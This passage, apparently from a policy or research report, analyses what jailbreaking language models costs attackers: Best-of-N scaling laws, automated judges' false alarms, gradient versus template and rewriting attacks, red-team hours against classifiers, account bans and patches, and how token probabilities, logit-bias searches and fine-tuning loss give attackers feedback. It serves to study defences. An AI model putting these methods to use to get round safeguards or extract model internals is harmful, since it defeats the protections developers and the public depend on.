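Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had used much the same statistics a few months earlier. They explain that fitting a straight line to the early part of a curve, as the Best-of-N study did, can mislead because the points all come from the same tries and so are not independent evidence. The slope over the first hundred tries may also come from fairly easy requests that are unrelated to the hard ones that matter later. They recommend giving most of the testing budget to the hardest requests. They also point out that the statistical model assumes fresh, independent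 tries. It therefore leaves out attackers who study each refusal and adapt, as a competent person would.

### When failures fall faster

If every request succeeds at a reasonable rate, there is no long tail of hard requests and the power law no longer holds. Schaeffer and colleagues had already noticed this with Llama 3 8B, where every request in the test set succeeded within the allowed tries and failures fell faster than any power law.

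Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a formula that covers both cases:

share unanswered after N tries ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here C and ν are constants like those in the power law, and μ depends on the most resistant requests. If some requests have almost no chance of being answered on any try, μ is zero and the power law remains. If an attack gives even the hardest request some minimum chance of success, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. If that minimum is 1% per try, fewer than one request in 20,000 would still be unanswered after 1,000 tries.

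Which case applies depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's safety training. When Halder and colleagues added crafted attack text to the requests, the attack's failure rate on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, fell much faster than a power law with repeated attempts. On GPT-4.5, it still roughly followed a power law. According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the general pattern held for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, across two attack methods and two test sets.

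*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and the exponential ending. Biroli attacked open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and, for two of them, made up to 10,000 tries on each of 400 requests. The exponent changed with the number of tries. On the smaller of the two models, it rose from about 0.1 at the second try to more than 2 after several hundred. A bell curve for the logarithm of p describes this better than a Beta distribution does, because it puts fewer requests at values of p very close to zero. Fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, Biroli's formula predicted the share of requests still unanswered after many more tries to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta formula was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

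These errors probably make forecasts of the attacker's success too low. If the exponent keeps rising, a forecast with a fixed exponent overestimates how many requests will remain unanswered. Of Feng and colleagues' twelve forecasts for 1,000 tries, nine were too low and two too high. The Best-of-N forecasts were also too low for the weaker models. A developer who extrapolates from 100 tries to 10,000 should expect the true ASR to be somewhat higher than the formula gives.

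Biroli argues that the exponential ending comes from the size of the test set. Suppose the list in the earlier table stopped at requests with p = 0.01%. The curve would look like a power law up to about 10,000 tries. After that, only the hardest group would be left, and the number unanswered would fall exponentially. By 100,000 tries almost none would remain, whereas the endless list would still have 4% unanswered. In Biroli's data, the bend did come later when the test set had more requests. But Biroli tested random alterations, mostly to the numerical form of the input, which a user with text access cannot reach. Halder and colleagues used crafted attack text, which may well raise the minimum chance of success for every request. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to repeat the Halder experiment with many more requests.

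### False alarms add up

All of these curves depend on how answers are classified as harmful. With millions of answers, the judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes accumulate with the number of tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, then after 1,000 tries it will have flagged at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model being attacked has never complied. Such errors would also produce an exponential curve, since they give every request the same small chance of "success" on each try.

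In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) had people rate 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, the raters found only 1,437 harmful, or 22% (the printed percentages are swapped). Four other judges, tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, did only slightly better than chance on average. False alarms especially inflated the measured success of Best-of-N attacks. Biroli's audit also found false alarms. People agreed with 14% of one judge's harmful verdicts and 79% of another's.

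The original Best-of-N rates are fairly safe from this objection because people read the flagged answers, but the later forecasts are not. In Feng and colleagues' data, random variation had an ASR@1,000 of 98% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct according to one judge and 88% according to the other. Their method predicts quite accurately the success rate a given judge will report after 1,000 tries. That is useful to an evaluator, but the rate may overstate an attacker's real success. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, whether or not the instructions would have worked, so even 22% may be too high.

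### Counting computation instead of tries

Best-of-N attempts all take about the same amount of computation, but an attack that uses gradients does far more computation per step than one that only sends text. Ehghaghi and colleagues' risk-compute curves, described in the first section, include all of this computation, as well as that of any helper model that rewrites the prompts. The main summary figure is the average computation per request, in TFLOPs (trillions of operations), at which half the requests have succeeded. If an attack doesn't reach 50% success within its ten-step limit, the figure is infinite.

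Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks on ten models from three families, using 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from a second test set. The first attack puts the request into ready-made templates. The second uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. Both need only text access. The third uses gradients to search for text that makes a harmful answer more likely, which requires access to the weights. The table gives the computation each attack needed to reach a 50% success rate on HarmBench.

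| Model | Templates (TFLOPs) | Rewriting (TFLOPs) | Gradients (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient attack needed more than 17 times as much computation as the templates. It succeeded on 73% of requests after ten steps, compared with 94% for the templates. An unreliable judge is very unlikely to have reversed that order. Each step of the gradient attack runs the model on 128 candidate texts and takes roughly 180 TFLOPs by the paper's cost formula, about eight times the total computation the templates used to reach a 50% success rate.

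The gradient attack costs twenty times as much on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, mostly because the largest has about 15 times as many parameters and so costs more to run. Larger models also resisted this attack somewhat better, but the ASR of the template attack after ten steps fell only from 99% to 94%.

Safety training had uneven effects too. Ehghaghi and colleagues followed Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The version from the first stage of fine-tuning was the hardest to attack. Templates got 50% of requests answered within ten steps on that version and 90% on the version from the last stage. Extra safety training made rewriting less effective against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but raised the success rate of the gradient attack from 36% to 67%. On that safety-trained model, the effort needed to reach 50%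 with templates varied about fivefold between subjects, and cybercrime took the least. An average over all subjects may therefore hide the subject that matters for a release decision.

In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) also compared several types of attack on a common scale of computation and found that prompting was generally more efficient than optimisation. When both kinds of attack started from the same point, rewriting the prompt made more progress. They describe success with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, so an attacker eventually has to change methods to improve further, whereas under a power law more computation always brings some further success. Their attacks mostly learn from earlier steps while Best-of-N tries are independent, so both descriptions may be right for the attacks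 they cover.

Measuring an attack by its computation leaves out the work of inventing it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as requiring no computation, though developers are likely to patch such jailbreaks in newer models. Ehghaghi and colleagues also used templates that others had already invented, and the small open models in their study had no developer watching for those templates.

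The costs are also so small that few attackers would notice the difference. For 200 requests, the gradient runs took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, and the other two attacks took half an hour to an hour in all. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, that is at most 5 cents per request for gradients and half a cent for the others.

### What the comparison implies about weights

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether attack texts optimised using an open model's weights would work on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a hosted model whose weights the attacker does not have. Only 15% of requests succeeded within ten steps, and the success rate flattened early, so more computing on the first model would probably not have helped much. It is unclear which model they started from, because the methods section lists an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, while the results table and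 the discussion of it list the smallest Qwen2.5 model. If it was the Qwen2.5 model, the result may underestimate what an attacker could do with a source model closer to the target in size and ability.

On this evidence, gradients are a poor reason to want weights, because an attacker who only wants to find an input that works can usually do so with less effort through text. It is uncertain how far this applies to the most capable hosted models, since the largest model in the table has 7 billion parameters. The gradient search also ran for only ten steps, which is short for a method that improves its text a little at a time. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025), which covers more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, found that the success of model-written jailbreaks depends on how capable the attacker is compared with the target. By that measure, a 7-billion-parameter model that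 rewrites prompts successfully against targets its own size would do much worse against a frontier model. An attacker can use a stronger model for the rewriting, but stronger models may refuse to help. The UK AI Security Institute, however, found that robustness is almost unrelated to general ability, which suggests that a more capable target is not necessarily harder to attack. The two findings need not conflict, because the institute's testers could devise new attacks themselves, but neither makes it possible to estimate the effort of attacking a leading model from results on small ones.

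The comparison also doesn't put an upper limit on how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it to stop refusing instead of searching for inputs that get past its refusals, and none of these experiments tried such training.

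## What classifiers, account bans and patches add to the cost

The small open models in those computing experiments had only their own training to protect them. Companies that host leading models also run classifiers, ban accounts and patch the attacks they learn about. In the sum from the first section, classifiers mainly raise the discovery cost D, account bans raise the cost c of each flag, and patches reduce the number of uses n. Testers have measured the effect of classifiers quite thoroughly, but almost nothing is public about the effects of bans and patches.

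### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures discovery cost by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This is much harder than getting one harmful reply. AISI's two best-known results, 10 minutes for one system and 7 hours for another, both concern biological misuse. The tester only had to find and apply a public attack on the first system, but had to invent one for the second. Part of the 40-fold increase therefore comes from blocking known attacks, and nobody knows how long the first system would have lasted if the public attack had failed.

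Davies, the head of the institute's red team, gave more comparisons in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). All the times below are for experts looking for a universal jailbreak.

| What differs | Harder case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| System (released six months apart, biology) | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Subject (same model) | About 5 hours for biological misuse | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
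| Developer (recent models) | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |
| Kind of access | Closed models | Open weights, about 15 times easier |

According to AISI, open-weight models took about as little time to break as the less well-defended hosted systems. Hosting a model therefore adds little time by itself, and some developers had added few extra defences or had concentrated them on one subject. AISI thinks subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend because a strict filter blocks less legitimate work. Even within one subject, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

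Robustness had almost no link to general ability in a public competition in which people attacked many models. AISI compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with the average success rate of attacks on it. Differences in ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies saw a slight tendency for more capable models to resist better, but it was far smaller than the 40-fold difference between the two systems.

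Davies also calls hours "a pretty rough metric". His team has got better at attacking over its two years of work, so an hour of its time in 2025 probably represents more skill than an hour in 2024. AISI thinks a novice would need far longer, but gives no figure.

Cyber misuse may have become harder since then. In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every request OpenAI had marked as malicious cyber use, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If cyber requests were among the ones that took 10 minutes in 2025, this is a large improvement. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would cost more than $700,000 at an assumed rent of $1 an hour. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks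 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to an account of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent.

These results are hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, at more than $14,000. Six hours of an expert's time at an assumed $200 an hour would cost $1,200. Before FAR.AI began testing, OpenAI had patched the attacks AISI reported, which may explain some of the difference. FAR.AI also tested only fixed combinations of known techniques and left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. The $14,000 figure therefore applies to only one way of searching, and a person who can invent attacks may pay much less.

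In their own data, skilled attacks on weaker models succeeded much more often than random ones. Of 1,000 random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. None of the combinations, random or skilled, was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

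### Thousands of hours against one classifier

The longest tests of a single safeguard were of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In automated tests, a revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing power than the unguarded model.

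In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. To win, a participant had to get the model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak.

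The 3,700 hours are the total for 339 participants, so they can't be compared directly with AISI's 7, which is the time one expert spent. The average participant in the public test spent about 11 hours. Many of them must have repeated one another's failures, and some were presumably just curious. An attacker who hires one of the best jailbreakers doesn't have to pay for the other participants' hours.

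The public test was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and took no action against users who repeatedly triggered them. The result is therefore good evidence about the classifier alone, without bans or patches.

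Anthropic has since replaced the system with one that first runs a check that takes little computation on every exchange, using the model's own internal activity, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The extra computation fell to about 1%. In a month of real traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the original.

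Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of testing and none in 1,700 is weak evidence of improvement. If testers still found one every 3,700 hours on average, they would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700. The rate of serious vulnerabilities is better evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new version, reports one per 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any system the company had tested.

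### A few hundred dollars in queries

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that broke two deployed classifiers, spending about $330 in queries on Anthropic's and $210 on OpenAI's. The attack needed only text access. Afterwards, the guarded models' answers to new questions about biological misuse were scored on how many of the expected technical details they contained. The average score was 68% for Anthropic, with some extra prompting, and 76% for OpenAI.

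These sums understate what it takes to break the best classifiers, because they leave out the work of developing the attack. The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, but it also took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the inventors' help. If development took one person three months at $15,000 a month, D was about $45,000, more than 130 times the query bill. AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled people with less time and smaller budgets. AISI also withheld its code and some details of the method, so a newcomer would have to redo some of the development work.

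For hosted models, the most important condition is that the developers had exempted the testers' accounts from bans. AISI says that so many flags would probably have led to ordinary accounts being closed.

### What closed accounts would add

The 660,000 queries cost $330, or a twentieth of a cent each. Almost any penalty for a flagged query would be larger than that. Suppose the classifier flags half the queries, the developer closes an account after 50 flags, and a new account costs $10. Each flag then costs the attacker 20 cents. At 330,000 flags, the attacker needs 6,600 accounts, which cost $66,000, or 200 times as much as the queries.

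All three assumptions are invented, and the result is proportional to the first and third. The number of flags an account survives is the hardest to guess from outside.

| Flags before closure | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Multiple of the $330 query bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330,000 | $3.3 million | 10,000 |
| 50 | 6,600 | $66,000 | 200 |
| 500 | 660 | $6,600 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 33 | $330 | 1 |

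The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has less than $30,000, and could not afford the accounts if the developer closes each one within about 110 flags, but could if the developer is slower. Bans also make repeated tries more expensive. In the previous section's example, the last 15 answers each took about 11,500 tries and cost $230. If half of those tries drew flags, and each flag added 20 cents in account costs, accounts would add $1,150 per answer.

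Bans can make automated searches very expensive, but they do much less against a skilled person working by hand. Participants in Anthropic's public test averaged about 80 exchanges an hour. At that pace, an expert who needs 7 hours to find a jailbreak sends fewer than 600 messages. If half draw flags, the expert loses six accounts, worth $60. On these assumptions, the expert's main expense is still time. Using the finished jailbreak may cost even less in banned accounts, since an attack that gets past the classifier draws few flags, at least until the developer searches its records for the same pattern.

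The table treats every account separately, so it may understate what a good developer could do. AISI recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, since a defence that judges each exchange alone will struggle to stop this kind of attack. A developer that recognises that hundreds of accounts belong to one customer can close them all at once, long before each has collected 50 flags.

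### Networks of false accounts

Attackers have used far more than the 6,600 accounts in the illustration. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models by training their own models on Claude's answers. By Anthropic's count, the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges. They bought access through resellers, one of which ran a network of more than 20,000 false accounts at once, about three times the number in the illustration, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Other developers had similar trouble, and according to Just Security, three leading American companies disclosed such campaigns that February.

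The campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account. If the automated attack could get as many from each account, it would need about 1,000 accounts, costing roughly $10,000. That estimate is probably too low, because the campaigns mostly copied ordinary reasoning and programming. A single request of that kind looks harmless, while questions about weapons set off classifiers that those requests would not have triggered. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a group that says it attacked hosted models claims that early account closures raised the cost per query on its verified accounts to about 3.1 times the standard price, far less than the 200-fold increase in the illustration.

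Large networks of accounts also leave traces. Anthropic used request metadata to link some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. A company in another country may not care much about being identified, but someone planning a biological attack would risk far more than losing a $10 account. That person would also have to trust a reseller who can read the requests.

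A well-funded organisation could still get enough accounts, though bans probably add thousands or tens of thousands of dollars to its costs. Bans are a larger obstacle for a lone novice, perhaps as much because of the contacts required as the money. A reseller could remove much of that obstacle by selling access to anyone who pays, but a customer who gets many accounts banned is expensive to serve, so the reseller would have reason to charge more or refuse.

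### What a patch takes away

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests them again. A successful patch blocks that jailbreak, but the attacker still knows how to look for another. AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up methods similar to the ones OpenAI had just blocked, according to Penligent.

The discovery cost therefore has two parts. M is the cost of inventing a method and R is the cost of running it again after a patch. If N is the total number of successes and n is the number between patches, then

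discovery cost per success = M/N + R/n

Suppose the attacker spends the $45,000 on development and wants 1,000 answers, and the developer patches after every 100. M then adds $45 to each answer. Without bans, a new run costs $330, or $3.30 per answer, so the patches add little to the attacker's cost. With the 6,600 accounts from the illustration, a new run costs $66,330, or $663 per answer. Patches therefore add much more to the cost when the developer also bans accounts, because the attacker has to buy new accounts to repeat the search.

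A patch that blocks only the exact text of an attack would do little against an automated method. When Anthropic researchers ran AISI's attack for a later study, one run produced 135 different versions, so a patch has to cover the whole family. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that some techniques let developers block a class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

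A patch also can't work until the developer knows about the attack and acts on it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. If nobody acted on the report, only the life of the model limited n. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about weapons, but the researchers who send them must sign agreements not to discuss what they found, even after a fix.

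As a result, outsiders know little about how long patches take or how well they work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long fixes take for each model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but a configuration problem kept even AISI from verifying the final version.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

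A jailbreak that gets an answer may still not get a useful one. After a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to Kovacs in SecurityWeek. Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent, for instance by disguising the request in a complicated way that the model has to work through. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on the hardest part of GPQA from 74% to 32%, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four choices.

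If every effective jailbreak made the model less capable, that loss would act as another safeguard. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, five Claude models and five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points, when it could reason at length. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5, a model from the previous year, did without a jailbreak.

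Most of the 28 jailbreaks in these averages could not get past the classifiers Anthropic had in service. AISI's automated attack got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past them and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Some elaborate jailbreaks from other sources got 52–92% past but reduced accuracy by about a third. An attacker without the skill or money for the automated method may therefore lose much more accuracy than the 7.7% average suggests.

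Performance fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed only recall. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues also gave an agentic task to a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse requests, and a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. One possible reason is that small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps has to be right and nobody corrects mistakes, a 7.7% loss per step leaves 45% of the original chance of finishing, and a 33.1% loss leaves 2%. A competent attacker would catch some of the errors, and a novice would catch fewer.

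The agent result doesn't hold for every jailbreak. Penligent reports that AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 supported long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, apparently without reducing the model's scores on public tests of hacking ability. Zhu and colleagues may also overstate how much of a model's ability an attacker keeps in practice. They tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and reported the best result, which only someone who already has the correct answers can identify.

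They conclude that developers should not argue that a model is safe because jailbreaks reduce its ability. The evidence supports this conclusion for leading models and skilled attackers. The loss of ability does raise costs for attackers with cruder jailbreaks, but a developer can't know in advance which jailbreak an attacker will have, and the trend across models suggests that the loss will shrink.

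### Evidence that would settle the value of bans

Safeguards on hosted models may be cheap to break, as the $330 attack suggests, or expensive, as the $66,000 illustration suggests. Which is closer to the truth depends on what share of an attacker's queries are flagged, how many flags it takes to close an account, and how many connected accounts close with it. Developers have this information in their records, but none has published it for accounts that were searching for jailbreaks. Data on the price of replacement accounts, and the time it takes to get them, would have to come from people who buy them.

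Developers should also publish how many innocent customers they ban. At Anthropic's reported mistaken-refusal rate of 0.05%, a business that sends 100,000 harmless requests will get about 50 flags. A rule that closes every account after 50 flags would eventually ban many large customers. A rule based on the share of requests flagged would be fairer, but developers would need to record how quickly it catches an attacker who also sends ordinary traffic.

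An experiment could answer most of this directly. AISI or another outside team could repeat AISI's automated attack through ordinary accounts it buys itself, with a fixed budget and without telling the staff who enforce the bans. It should count the accounts it loses and the total cost of reaching a universal jailbreak, then repeat the attack after the patch. If the team succeeds for $5,000, bans won't keep out a determined amateur who has the method. If it spends $100,000 without finding a jailbreak, the $330 figure is irrelevant to almost everyone except governments and large criminal groups. A second team of experts working by hand should face the same bans, because the arithmetic suggests they would lose only a few accounts.

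## What access to token probabilities adds

AISI's automated attack on the two classifiers took more than 600,000 queries, partly because each query revealed only whether the classifier had blocked the exchange. With token probabilities, an attacker learns more from each query. In published comparisons, the extra information helps a lot with some attacks, such as altering images to fool a model or copying part of a model, but surprisingly little with jailbreaks.

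### Graded feedback

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries, and a change of wording would make it comply twice in 10,000. An attacker who sees only text would need about 100,000 tries of each version to notice the difference, getting roughly 10 successes with one and 20 with the other. If the service reports the probability that the answer starts with a word of agreement, two queries may be enough, one for each version. The attacker can then keep the better version and try to improve it again, which a Best-of-N attacker never does.

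Token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of tries an attack needs, because they can show whether a change to the prompt brought it closer to working. A lock with four ten-digit dials takes up to 10,000 tries if the only feedback is whether it opens, but at most 40 if each dial clicks at the right digit. A prompt is harder to solve one piece at a time than a lock is, because the effect of changing one word depends on the others.

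An interface may also omit the probability an attacker wants. OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to the reference page *Create chat completion*, so a word with a probability of 0.01% may be left out. A model can also agree at first and then refuse in the next sentence, so a high probability of "yes" is only a rough sign that an attack will succeed.

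### Finding a hidden probability

A user can sometimes work out a probability that the service does not show. OpenAI's interface, for example, has a setting that adds a bias of between −100 and 100 to a token's raw score, though not every model supports every setting. The bias that is just large enough to make the model choose a token equals the gap between that token's score and the leading one. Each query shows whether a given bias is too small or too large, so the user can halve the range of possible gaps each time. If the range starts with width R, finding the gap to precision ε takes about

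log₂(R/ε) queries

With R = 100 and ε = 0.001, the search takes 17 queries, and each further decimal place takes three or four more. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule. The hidden probability is the leading token's probability multiplied by e^(−gap). If the leading token has a probability of 90% and the gap is 9, the hidden token has a probability of about 0.011%. This works best when the model always picks the token with the highest score. Random choices make the result less precise and the search longer.

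In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured how much seeing the probabilities helps an attacker. When they could use the bias setting and see the top five probabilities, each query revealed four scores. With the bias setting alone, their most efficient method took 3.7 queries per score. Without the probabilities, they therefore needed about 15 times as many queries, but they could still recover the scores.

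### Copying part of a production model

Carlini and colleagues used these scores to copy one layer of several OpenAI models. The last layer of a language model turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent directions as there are internal numbers. An attacker who collects enough complete sets of scores can count those directions to find the model's width (how many internal numbers it uses), then reconstruct the layer except for an unknown change of coordinates.

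Carlini and colleagues tested five models available in January 2024, with OpenAI's permission. Finding a model's width cost between $1 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed that all five answers were right. Extracting the whole layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. They only estimated the cost of extracting it from two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at $2,000 and $8,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of less than $1,000. OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish their figures for that model.

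OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, as one defence, stopping users from combining the bias setting with probabilities in one query, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. They saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer, and nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. The extraction did not make harmful answers easier to get, but it showed that two ordinary features can together reveal secret information.

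### The same attacks with and without probabilities

The best comparison for jailbreaks is in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks guided by token probabilities and attacks guided only by the model's text replies. In the text version, the attacker repeatedly asks the target model which of two inputs is closer to some goal and keeps that one.

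Asking a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for a confidence score from 1 to 100 did not work, because it gave only a few values, mostly 0, 5 and 95, which hid small improvements. When the same model compared two inputs, its choices agreed with its internal scores well enough to guide a search. It sometimes picked the worse input, but only when the two were nearly equal.

The jailbreak test used 50 harmful requests and allowed up to 200 queries for each. The query counts are averages for the text version, and there are no counts for the version with probabilities.

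| Model | Success before the search | With probabilities | Text only | Average queries, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

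In three of the four direct comparisons, both versions succeeded 100% of the time, so these comparisons cannot show whether probabilities saved queries. On GPT-4.1 mini, the text version did much better. Zhang and colleagues think the probability version may have set off the model's defences by pushing directly for an answer that starts with agreement. If so, the two attacks differ in more than the feedback they use. Both also started from attack texts that earlier researchers had tailored to each model. From a random start, the text version's success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78%, and the average number of queries rose to 27.9. Language models judged the answers and may have counted some failed attacks as successes, which would have raised all of these rates.

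Zhang and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that someone else's model will read. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 76.8% of 56 cases when the attacker could see token probabilities and 75.0% when the attacker could see only text, a difference of one case. On GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded in one more case with text alone than with probabilities.

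Probabilities helped far more with attacks that change an image slightly so that the model no longer recognises what it shows. With 57 images and up to 1,000 queries for each, probabilities gave the higher success rate on five of the six models that provided them. On GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded on 88% of images with probabilities and 51% without. The difference was largest for small models. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rates were 93% with probabilities and only 5% without, because the model could not really compare two images and always chose the first. On the 72-billion-parameter version, they were 83% and 47%. An attacker could remove much of the difference by first preparing the images on other, freely available models, which raised the rates on GPT-4o mini to 98% with probabilities and 95% without. These results are only weak evidence about misuse, because causing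 a model to misread an image is quite different from getting it to help with a weapon.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they compare inputs better. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, but the Claude results don't. The text-only image attack worked on 46% of images for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 26% for the more capable Claude Opus 4, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks better than Sonnet 3.5. A capable model's comparisons can give an attacker a substitute for probabilities, but its developer can train it to refuse to make them. GPT-4o mini already refused in the jailbreak tests. Developers can also look for long series of nearly identical questions.

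### Training loss as another source of feedback

A hosted fine-tuning service can reveal much the same information as token probabilities. During training, the service reports a loss for the uploaded examples, which is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. Developers need this number to see whether training is working. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) realised that if the training steps are small enough, the model hardly changes and the loss measures how close an input is to producing the answer an attacker wants. Their jobs looked ordinary to Google, but they used the service only to obtain these losses, not to weaken the model's refusals, which is the usual worry about fine-tuning.

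They tested this on 40 prompt injections against two of Google's Gemini models. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Model | Original text | Search with random numbers | Search with training loss | Time per example with training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 15 hours |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 60 hours |

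Random variation alone raised the attack's success rate by 16 to 19 percentage points, about what one would expect from Best-of-N sampling. Using the real losses added about 21 more points on each model. The random search ran for only 15 minutes per example, though, and nobody tested how well it would have done with 15 or 60 hours. Each example took 90 fine-tuning jobs, which Google did not charge for at the time, so the whole study cost less than $10. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the texts from the random search worked almost as well as those found using the real losses.

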